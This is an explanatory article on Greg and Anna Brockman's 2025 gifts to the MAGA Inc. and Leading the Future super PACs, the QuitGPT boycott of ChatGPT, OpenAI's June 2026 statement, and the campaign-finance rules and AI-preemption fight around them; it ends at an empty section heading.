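# Greg Brockman's super PAC donations, the QuitGPT boycott and OpenAI's response in 2026

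## The people, the organisations and the order of events

In autumn 2025 Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $50 million, split equally, to two American super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One was MAGA Inc., which supports President Donald Trump. The other was Leading the Future (LTF), which opposes candidates who favour strict regulation of artificial intelligence. News of the gift to MAGA Inc. set off a consumer boycott of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in early 2026, and OpenAI's own staff protested against the gift to LTF. On June 1, 2026 the company said that the Brockmans' support for LTF was personal and that no outside political group spoke for it. Much of the debate since then has been about whether a company can be separated from its president's politics, and what the money and the boycott achieved.

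OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) traces its creation to a fear that very capable AI might escape human control, and to the founders' belief that a non-profit was the most trustworthy body to build it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has been the company's public face in Washington. According to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, neither Brockman nor Anna had ever made a federal donation of comparable size. Brockman's standing inside the company has since grown, and by August 2026 he was effectively running OpenAI day to day while it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Outsiders will find it harder to treat a gift from someone in that position as private than a gift from an early investor.

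Make America Great Again Inc. (MAGA Inc.) is the main super PAC supporting Trump. Its filing showed that it entered 2026 with almost $300 million (Singh, 2026, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*). The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, calculated that 96 percent of the group's funds came from donors of $1 million or more.

LTF is younger and has a narrower purpose. Its backers, the best known of whom are the Brockmans and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched it in August 2025 as a $100 million network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, described a plan to support friendly Democrats and Republicans in state and national politics, and to oppose politicians whom the group sees as holding the industry back. A rival network, Public First,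 favours AI safeguards and has large backing from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* attributes the QuitGPT campaign to a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers. They ask people to cancel paid subscriptions, delete the app and move to another chatbot. In *Raving Against the Machine* (2026), an interview by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information, the organisers called the MAGA Inc. gift "the spark". They recalled that OpenAI began as a non-profit and said that "all of a sudden, it's funding MAGA." "It" refers to OpenAI, although the donors were Brockman and his wife. The campaign and OpenAI disagree mainly over whether it is fair to attribute the couple's gift to the company.

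### Three kinds of political group

OpenAI's defence depends on distinctions in American election law. The company said in June that it had given nothing to any super PAC and had no employee-funded PAC. LTF's network also includes a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit named after a section of the tax code. These three types of organisation have different rules on who can give them money and what they must disclose about their donors.

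Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do so independently of the candidates. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that individuals may give unlimited amounts to committees that do only this kind of spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws and publishes committees' reports, combined the two rulings in an advisory opinion, *AO 2010-11* (2010). It concluded that individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may all give to such a committee without limit. The committee that requested the opinion promised to refuse money from foreign nationals and federal contractors, among others.

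Despite this freedom, a super PAC may not give money to a campaign. It pays for what the FEC calls independent expenditures, which are messages that expressly urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate or party. By comparison, one person may give a candidate's own campaign $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election (Inside Political Law, *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026*, 2025).

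A super PAC must also name its donors. The statute, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), requires political committees to identify everyone who gives more than $200 in a year, with the date and the amount. But the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the donor on the form need not be the original source of the money. For example, the Brennan Center found that MAGA Inc. had received more than $21 million from a group whose own donors are not public.

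An employee-funded PAC works on a much smaller scale. Companies generally may not put their own money into federal candidates' campaigns, but they may sponsor a committee that does. The FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* gives the legal name for such a committee as a "separate segregated fund", because its money must be kept in a different bank account from the company's. The company may pay the fund's running costs and control it. Donations to the fund must come from individuals. The fund may not ask the general public for money, according to the FEC's *Who may be solicited for an SSF contribution*. It may ask shareholders and executive and administrative staff, according to *Annual Political Law Seminar* (Ricciardelli, 2024), a set of slides for people who run such committees.

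Each donor may give the fund at most $5,000 a year. According to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*, the fund may give a candidate $3,500 per election, or $5,000 once it qualifies as a "multicandidate" committee. The fund would need 5,000 people giving the maximum to raise in one year what the Brockmans gave LTF. It must also name donors who give more than $200. It gives a company direct access because it can donate to a campaign, which a super PAC cannot do. It carries the company's name, so voters know whose views it represents.

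The 501(c)(4) is the least transparent of these groups. It is a non-profit that must work mainly for "social welfare". The IRS, the federal tax agency, counts lobbying for legislation as social welfare work, even when it is the group's main activity. The group may also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not its primary activity. Federal law does not limit how much donors can give it. The group reports large donors to the IRS but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*, does not have to name them publicly.

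Election spending is an exception. When a 501(c)(4) group spends more than $250 on independent expenditures in a given election, it must report to the FEC, and since a 2018 court decision it must name donors who gave more than $200 to influence federal elections. The FEC (2018) issued guidance to that effect. The rule does not cover advertisements that praise or attack a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. The public therefore knows about the Brockmans' $50 million partly because they gave it to a super PAC. If they had given the same sum for policy advertising to Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) in LTF's network, the group would not have had to publish their names.

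### State AI laws and federal preemption

LTF cares most about state laws. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes. A national law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. Supporters want it because a company that sells one product across the country would otherwise have to follow many different sets of rules. When LTF launched, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, warned that a "patchwork of regulation" would slow AI down and make America lose its lead over China. Opponents reply that if Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on strong rules of its own, it will remove existing protections and may never replace them.

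The fight over state AI regulation began before the Brockmans donated. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, but the proposal failed in the Senate after objections from both parties. Republicans tried again in November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

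On June 4, 2026, three days after OpenAI's statement, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next serious attempt, a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would freeze state laws about AI development and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

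The White House has also tried to override state AI laws by executive order, without Congress, but its power to do so is disputed. The privacy group EPIC maintains that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to a late-November Broadband Breakfast article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If EPIC is right, anyone who wants preemption needs votes in the House and Senate, and a super PAC that spends on congressional races is an obvious way to seek them. The November elections did not settle the matter. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive them, though she thinks a federal standard has become possible.

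### The order of events

- August 2025: LTF launches, with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz among its backers.
- Autumn 2025: the Brockmans give $25 million to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to LTF. LTF expects another $25 million from them in 2026.
- January 2, 2026: journalists find the first of these gifts in MAGA Inc.'s filing with the FEC. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) is among the first reports.
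- Early February 2026: QuitGPT spreads on Reddit and Instagram. In the same month LTF tells *The New York Times* that the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March. It does not.
- June 1, 2026: OpenAI publishes its statement on political advocacy.
- June 11, 2026: Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports on OpenAI and LTF. Brockman tells staff in a Slack message that he has "no plans to donate more at this time".
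- July 2026: a group of OpenAI employees say they will pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that wants stricter AI rules.
- September 30, 2026: *The New York Times* reveals that the Brockmans have dropped the second gift. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, summarises that report and quotes the June message.
- November 3, 2026: voters elect a new Congress. Alex Bores, the New York state legislator on whom the rival AI networks had spent most heavily, is not on the ballot, having lost his primary in June.

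Readers who first encountered the story in June 2026 could easily get this order wrong, because much of that month's coverage treated the boycott as news. On June 10, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described a campaign that was gaining attention as OpenAI moved towards a stock market listing. A week later, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) put 700,000 pledges in its headline, a figure that its editors later dated to mid-February. Readers who saw such articles alongside the June 1 statement could conclude that the statement started the boycott, or that OpenAI wrote it in response to the boycott.

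The dates rule out the first idea. Geo News (2026) reported on February 12 that the campaign had begun at the start of that month, almost four months before the statement.

The reporting points to pressure from OpenAI's staff, though the second idea fits the dates. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and begins with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, giving employees a preview of the post on June 1. Staff had criticised the LTF gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) fits that complaint better than it fits QuitGPT's, because it addresses questions about LTF by name but does not mention the boycott or the MAGA Inc. gift that started it.

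QuitGPT may still have had some influence. Employees read the news, and a public campaign may have made it easier for them to object. The Guardrails Alliance has credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it was referring to Brockman's decision to give LTF no more money. As a rival of LTF, it also had reasons to present that decision as a victory.

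## What the Brockmans gave and why

Greg and Anna Brockman made both of their large gifts in September 2025 and split each one evenly. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists $12.5 million from each of them on September 12. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, citing FEC records, reports the same split for their gift to MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) also dates that gift to September.

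LTF's report lists Greg Brockman's employer as OpenAI and his occupation as president and co-founder. The form has an employer field for individual donors, so the entry isn't evidence that OpenAI supplied the money, though it does make the gift easy to misread. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network's finances, also groups personal donations by related company, so a reader skimming it could easily mistake the couple's money for OpenAI's.

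### How much of each group's money came from the couple

LTF collected $50.1 million by the end of 2025, and the Brockmans gave half of it. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on August 22, three weeks before the Brockmans did, and a company listed in the filing as Perplex AI Inc. gave $100,000.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 lists another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, on February 11, but not the further gift that LTF expected from the Brockmans. Their share of LTF's money therefore fell from a half to a third. Citation Needed puts the committee's fundraising for the whole election cycle at $75.1 million, exactly the sum of the contributions in those two reports, so the Brockmans' share stayed at a third.

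If the couple had paid again, they and Andreessen Horowitz would have given $50 million each. That adds up to the $100 million LTF advertised at its launch, so that figure probably included promises as well as cash. Even without the second payment, the committee still held $51.1 million on March 31, 2026. It had paid out $24.4 million since its creation, slightly less than the Brockmans' gift, and most of that went to other political committees.

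The Brockmans gave about 22 percent of the money MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of 2025. NOTUS put the committee's receipts for the whole year at more than $289 million, and MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) shows that $176.9 million of this had arrived by the end of June, which leaves about $112 million for the second half. In January 2026 news outlets reported a second-half total of $102 million, which would make the couple's share almost a quarter, but that figure covers only July 1 to December 22, as Singh noted.

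| Committee and period | Total raised | Brockmans' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc., July 1 to December 22, 2025 | $102 million | 25% |
| MAGA Inc., July to December 2025 | about $112 million | 22% |
| MAGA Inc., all of 2025 | just over $289 million | 9% |
| LTF, August to December 2025 | $50.1 million | 50% |
| LTF, August 2025 to March 2026 | $75.1 million | 33% |
| LTF and its affiliated super PACs, whole election cycle | $80.8 million | 31% |

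The same $25 million mattered far more to LTF than to MAGA Inc. Without the Brockmans, LTF would have relied on one donor for nearly all its money in its first months. MAGA Inc. would still have raised more in 2025 than any earlier president's super PAC had in the year after an election. According to the Brennan Center, the previous record was $57 million, set by groups supporting Joe Biden.

### Whether they were MAGA Inc.'s largest donors

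Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave more to MAGA Inc. in 2025 than the Brockmans did. MAGA Inc.'s report for the first half of the year lists $10 million from the company on February 14, and Bloomberg Government found another $20 million in the second half. The Brennan Center also gives $30 million as the total for the committee's largest donor. *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026), a critical profile of Brockman by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, wrongly calls the couple the committee's largest donors that year.

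The claim probably started as a true statement about a shorter period. Fox News, for example, reported in January that Brockman had made the largest contribution of the second half of 2025. That is true only if Greg and Anna count as one donor, because each gave $12.5 million and Foris DAX gave $20 million.

Counting the Brockmans together seems fair, since they gave identical sums to the same two committees in the same month. But then other linked donors should be counted together too. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, also gave MAGA Inc. a combined $25 million, which ties them with the Brockmans for second place. Counted separately, each of the Brockmans ranks below Jeffrey Yass, an investor and longtime Republican donor who gave $16 million.

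The Revolving Door Project makes a second error in its July 2026 profile, reporting that Brockman gave "at least $50 million" to LTF. The filings show $25 million from the couple. LTF had said they would give $50 million in total, so the Project may have counted the promise as a payment.

The Brockmans' gifts were still large. In the 2025 figures that NOTUS compiled, Elon Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees, the most of any individual, and Yass gave nearly $54.5 million. The Brockmans' combined $50 million came close to Yass's total.

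### From $2,700 to $25 million

Before September 2025, Greg Brockman's largest federal donation was $2,700. NOTUS found in FEC records that he gave that amount to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. Two years later he gave the same amount to Patrick McHenry, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, according to the Revolving Door Project. Greg's half of the LTF gift was more than 4,600 times as large as either donation.

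Brockman's older donations are too small to show much about his politics, but they do rule out the explanation that he was already a committed Republican donor and gave more only because he had become richer. The change surprised some people close to him, according to NOTUS's summary of a report in *The Information*. But Brockman had argued for minimal government regulation before, NOTUS reported.

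Brockman's colleagues gave much less. Gizmodo reviewed the 2025 donations of OpenAI's leaders and found only a handful, mostly of a few thousand dollars and to candidates of both parties. Sam Altman's largest were $7,000 to a fund for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. These records show no sign of a common plan among OpenAI's executives to support Trump through personal donations, although Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after the 2024 election.

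### Brockman's reasons

On New Year's Eve 2025, Brockman wrote on X that he and Anna had begun "getting involved politically, including through political contributions." Two days later, journalists found the MAGA Inc. gift in the committee's filing, so he may have wanted to explain it before others did. In the passages NOTUS quoted, he argued that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly at home and keep the country competitive abroad.

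Brockman gave a fuller account to *Wired* in 2026. According to Gizmodo's report on that interview, he described himself as an apolitical technology founder and wanted to encourage government support for AI while the technology was getting bad press. He expected AI to be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and said the most important task was to get it right and make it benefit everyone.

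Together, these remarks make a serious argument. If AI will matter more than any earlier technology, the choices governments make about it in the next few years could matter more than almost anything else they do. If the public is turning against AI, politicians may restrict it in ways that slow useful work at home while other countries carry on. Someone who believes this and has the money has a reason to support officials of any party who want to work with AI developers. Trump's government was in office and friendly to the industry. At a White House meeting with technology leaders in September 2025, the same month as the gifts, Brockman thanked Trump because "this administration has really embraced AI", according to the Revolving Door Project.

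On this view, a gift to MAGA Inc. supports Trump's policy on one subject without endorsing the rest of his programme. That would fit Brockman's refusal to discuss ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, in the *Wired* interview, and the decision to give to LTF, which supports candidates of both parties.

In May 2026 Brockman told *The Wall Street Journal* that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to Stan, whose summary does not identify which ones. The remark is believable, because super PAC donors do not normally approve each advertisement. But he made it eight months after the money had changed hands, and it did not address LTF's purpose. A donor could dislike a particular campaign and still want Congress to override state AI laws.

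Brockman's argument explains the LTF gift much better than the MAGA Inc. gift. MAGA Inc., unlike LTF, has no particular interest in AI, and Trump cannot legally run for president again. In early February 2026, the only spending by MAGA Inc. since the 2024 election that the Brennan Center could find was $1.7 million to support a Republican in a special election for a House seat in Tennessee. A donor who mainly wanted better AI policy could have given all $50 million to LTF.

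Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist who had once given $33,400 to Clinton's side, was another new MAGA Inc. donor. She gave $5 million in autumn 2025, and told NOTUS that she objected to the Biden administration's immigration policy and the Democrats' position on voter identification. These are common reasons for changing parties, but Brockman has offered none like them in public and talks only about AI. If AI is his only reason, the MAGA Inc. gift makes sense either as a reward for Trump's AI policy or, as Brockman's critics suspect, as a way to stay on good terms with him.

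### The case that the gifts served OpenAI

Critics point first to what OpenAI stands to gain. The Decoder's January report on the MAGA Inc. gift, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*, noted that the company would benefit from the lighter regulation Trump's administration had promised, including its plan to regulate AI nationally instead of state by state. It added that large donors may hope for access to the administration or influence over its decisions.

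LTF wants much the same policy. Fortune (2025) reported when LTF launched that it would align with the approach of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favours private industry on regulation. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, notes that LTF's other main funder, Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor in OpenAI, so the firm also has a stake in OpenAI's success. Of the $75.1 million that LTF had raised by March 2026, all but $100,000 came from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz.

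Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's founders, also each gave $3 million to Trump's committee, MAGA Inc., in the first half of 2025, according to the committee's report. The Brockmans followed their LTF partners in giving to both groups, LTF for congressional and state races and MAGA Inc. for the president.

The president matters to OpenAI for more than regulation. In January 2025 Brockman was at the White House when Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centres. The Revolving Door Project says that Brockman has sought government-backed loan guarantees to reduce the cost of such projects, and that the administration has tried to speed up data centre construction. A friendly Congress could override state laws, but much of the help with construction comes from the executive branch. Critics can point to that help as a motive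 for the pro-Trump gift, which is the one Brockman's own argument explains least well.

They can also point to its size. The Brockmans gave about ten times as much in one month as OpenAI spent on lobbying from 2023 to 2025, which the Revolving Door Project puts at $5.01 million.

The evidence that the money bought access is weaker. The Revolving Door Project lists several times Brockman met Trump or joined official events, including a dinner for the Saudi crown prince in November 2025 and, reportedly, a trip to Japan with Trump. But Brockman attended the Stargate announcement almost eight months before giving MAGA Inc. anything, so the gift may have helped him keep his access but cannot have created it. He was also one of fifty American executives at the Saudi dinner, and the White House had other obvious reasons to invite the president of OpenAI.

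The critics' other main evidence is what happened to other donors. The Brennan Center argues that many of MAGA Inc.'s donors stand to benefit from Trump's policies. Its examples include Elizabeth Fago, who gave the committee $1 million weeks before Trump pardoned her son, Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. Walczak's pardon application mentioned her political donations. Benjamin Landa gave $5 million and became ambassador to Hungary. Foris DAX, the company behind Crypto.com, gave $30 million. In early 2026, the chairman of the federal commodities regulator announced that the federal government intended to regulate prediction markets and exclude the states, which NOTUS called a massive win for Crypto.com. That example is the closest to Brockman's situation, because the AI industry also wants one national regulator instead of many state ones.

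Still, a list of donors who did well is weak evidence that their donations brought those benefits, because it leaves out donors who received nothing and companies that benefited without giving. Landa's embassy post and Walczak's pardon also benefited them as individuals, and the Brennan Center names no similar benefit for the Brockmans. In discussing them, it says that the AI industry has liked Trump's approach to AI. OpenAI's competitors also benefit from that approach, whether or not they donated.

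Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 shows how hard it is to connect a donation to a decision. An earlier draft had asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before wider release. The version Trump signed cut the period to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI presumably preferred the shorter period. But *Politico* had traced the collapse of the earlier plan to Sacks, who took the industry's concerns to Trump the night before the expected signing. If that account is right, the industry had considerable influence even without the Brockmans' $25 million.

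The amount is also odd if the Brockmans wanted access. Jared Isaacman gave MAGA Inc. $2 million and became the head of NASA, and other executives attended the same White House dinners without giving anything close to $25 million. A purely commercial donor would probably have tried a smaller sum first. But OpenAI's plans for data centres run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $50 million is small by comparison.

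Crypto.com's operator gave in its own name, so it was clearly acting in its own interest. Brockman's motive is harder to determine, because he would give in nearly the same way whether he wanted to help the public or OpenAI. He helps run a company that builds AI, and if he believes AI will benefit everyone, he will see little conflict between the public good and the company's good. He could be sincere about that and still give money exactly where OpenAI would want it to go.

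The strongest evidence that OpenAI's interests factored into Brockman's decisions is his own message to staff in June 2026, which Stan quotes. Brockman wrote that he had no plans to give LTF more and that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company". The message shows that by June he was weighing how his political giving affected OpenAI, but it concerns a gift he did not make and cannot prove what he was thinking nine months earlier.

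## How Leading the Future is built and how it campaigns

Leading the Future (LTF) does almost no campaigning under its own name. It collects large donations and passes them to other committees, which pay for the advertisements. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group that filed a complaint about the network with the FEC, found that LTF had not reported any independent expenditures by late April.

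### From a donor to an advertisement

The Brockmans' September 2025 gift went first into LTF's account, and most of it probably then went to two other super PACs. American Mission, which registered with the FEC five days after LTF, supports only Republicans, and Think Big, which registered in October 2025, supports only Democrats. Their mission statements are almost identical except for the name of the party.

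LTF had sent each of them $10 million by the end of March 2026. It sent each another $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts LTF's total payments by the eve of the election at roughly $52 million, of which those transfers make up $40 million. Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That committee backed Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. In mid-October 2026 the network began advertising through another committee, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

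American Mission and Think Big then pay for the advertisements. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". An American Mission advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. The McAdams advertisement gave viewers no indication that a third of LTF's money came from a couple who had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc.

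Public First, LTF's rival, campaigns in much the same way. It also has a Democratic and a Republican super PAC, and Koltai found that their advertisements likewise changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience and did not mention AI. Voters may reasonably dislike both networks for running advertisements that hide their sponsor's real interest, but the practice is a poor reason to prefer one network to the other.

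The network's spending leans Republican. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million of spending across 50 races, half of it supporting Republicans and 28 percent supporting Democrats. The remaining 22 percent went on attacking one Democrat, Alex Bores. LTF's committees have so far spent nothing against any Republican.

Build American AI, the 501(c)(4), works alongside these committees. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it at its launch as an offshoot of LTF that would run ads about legislation while LTF focused on the midterm races. Nathan Leamer is its executive director.

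### The Fairshake model and the people who run LTF

LTF's founders modelled it on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million that year, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. They helped politicians of either party who supported the industry and tried to end the careers of those who did not. A person familiar with the strategy told *The New Yorker* that "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Many of their advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency, including one that just called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully".

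Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her Senate primary in California, and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted when LTF launched. It won almost all the races it entered. That record slightly overstates how well the method works, because a committee can improve its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. But the method doesn't depend only on winning races, because some politicians will change their position before a large fund spends anything if they believe it will be used against them. By this logic, the $31.5 million that LTF still held at the end of June 2026 was useful even unspent.

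LTF also copied Fairshake's use of separate committees for each party. A candidate in a Democratic primary can more easily accept help from a committee that supports only Democrats, even if both parties' committees get their money from the same source. The Intercept (2026) contrasted this structure with the short-lived "pop-up" super PACs that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, had used.

Josh Vlasto is the most direct link between the two groups. He was Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist before he became one of LTF's two leaders, and he is also Think Big's treasurer. He earlier worked for two Democrats, as press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. LTF's other leader, Zac Moffatt, comes from Republican politics. He was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and is chief executive of Targeted Victory,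 a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. The firm has worked for more than 1,000 campaigns and organisations, according to LTF's launch announcement, reprinted in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Chris Lehane, who ran much of the political work at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and is now OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined the early conversations that led to LTF.

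Leading the Future (LTF) is modeled on Fairshake, but its funding differs in a way that matters for OpenAI. Fairshake's main donors included the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple, which gave in their own names, so their involvement was clear. OpenAI's involvement in LTF is less clear because the company gave nothing in its own name, while its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

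AI is also harder to protect in this way than cryptocurrency was. Few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency law in 2024, but by 2026 many were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance group Public Citizen told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

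### Why the published totals disagree

LTF's fundraising totals range from $75 million to more than $140 million, and two quite different figures happen to be $125 million.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | LTF, August 2025 | Commitments at launch |
| $125 million | LTF, for 2025 | Announced fundraising, far above what LTF's FEC report shows |
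| More than $140 million | LTF, April 2026 | Announced fundraising for LTF and affiliated groups |
| $125 million | Campaign Legal Center, May 2026 | FEC entries, with $50 million counted twice |
| $75.1 million | LTF's FEC reports to March 2026 | Contributions that LTF received |

The announced totals are higher than the filings at least partly because they seem to include promised donations. When LTF announced the $140 million, it was still expecting another $25 million from the Brockmans, which would have brought its receipts to $100.1 million.

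Build American AI probably accounts for much of the rest. Its fundraising does not appear in the super PACs' reports, and it had about $50 million in cash at the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). About $40 million in gifts to the non-profit would close the gap, though this is an estimate because Build American AI does not have to publish its donors. If the $50 million figure is right, the part of the network with undisclosed donors had more cash in late summer than LTF had reported two months earlier.

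The critics arrived at $125 million differently. Campaign Legal Center listed $50 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from Marc Andreessen, $25 million from Ben Horowitz, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company. The first three entries describe the same $50 million, so the list counts it twice. Koltai also gives $125 million and cites FEC records.

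FEC rules attribute a partnership's contribution to the partners as well as to the partnership, so one payment can appear under several names. Citation Needed lists $12.5 million for each Andreessen Horowitz founder on August 22, 2025, and the same again on February 11, 2026. Leading the Future's own total of $75.1 million is too small to include another $50 million. The firm therefore made the other large gifts, and the records attribute half of the money to each founder. "Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million" and "Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each" are both fair descriptions of the same $50 million.

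The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the large technology companies, also thought the February money looked like a partner donation from the firm. It asked whether the money was new or fulfilled an earlier promise. An earlier promise is more likely, because the $100 million that LTF advertised at its launch probably already included this payment.

Citation Needed's tracker lists a total of $80.8 million for the network, which is probably about $5 million too high. The outside donors it lists gave just under $75.9 million. It lists $5.5 million raised by Think Big, but the only outside gift it shows for that committee is $500,000 from Ron Conway, an investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The other $5 million matches the size of one of LTF's transfers to Think Big, which the tracker may have counted as new money. Excluding that amount raises the Brockmans' share of the network's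 disclosed funds from 31 percent to 33 percent.

The smaller donors have attracted more attention than the size of their donations justifies. QuitGPT's organisers now run a separate campaign against LTF, and their website, *Bleeding the Future*, says that "ChatGPT & Palantir built" it. Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, is connected to LTF through Joe Lonsdale, one of its founders. His company Lonsdale Enterprises, not Palantir, gave American Mission $250,000, about a third of one percent of the network's disclosed money.

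### The case for a single national rulebook

According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), LTF's stated mission is to fight any policy that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation or delay AI's benefits, and to fight the people who support such policies. Its leaders therefore object to a patchwork of state laws and want Congress to write one set of rules for the whole country. Vlasto told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the candidates LTF supports will work for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework".

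Vlasto told CNBC that LTF wants a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. All three Democrats LTF endorsed in May 2026 had said that AI needed regulation.

LTF supports the RAISE Act, but in late 2025 Vlasto and Moffatt accused Bores, who wrote it, of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. New York's governor was then considering a weaker version. LTF may have opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker law. Those positions would be consistent, but its support for the law would then be little evidence of how it views strict rules.

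The phrase "a national framework" also omits the most important detail, how strict the framework would be. People who want tough safety tests and people who want almost no rules could both support a single national law. Public First backs some of the same protections as LTF, particularly for children online, and the two groups disagree most about whether Congress should override the states. Much of that disagreement would disappear if federal rules were at least as strong as the state laws they replaced, but LTF doesn't promise this in its slogans.

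The network put $10 million into promoting this case in November 2025, when Republicans in Congress were trying again to override state AI laws. Build American AI ran the campaign on television, online and on social media, and planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week, according to a CNBC story that Newsio (2025) reposted. Leamer said there was "broad public demand for congressional action". The campaign was aimed at Congress, since Trump had already called for one federal standard days earlier, on the same day that Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House.

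The calls are weak evidence of public demand, since an organisation with $10 million can generate many of them. The same caution applies to the nearly one million "grassroots" supporters Build American AI has claimed. The group found them through extensive paid advertising, according to Johnston in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. These supporters may be sincere, but their number depends partly on how much the group spent to find them.

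### Influencers paid to warn about China

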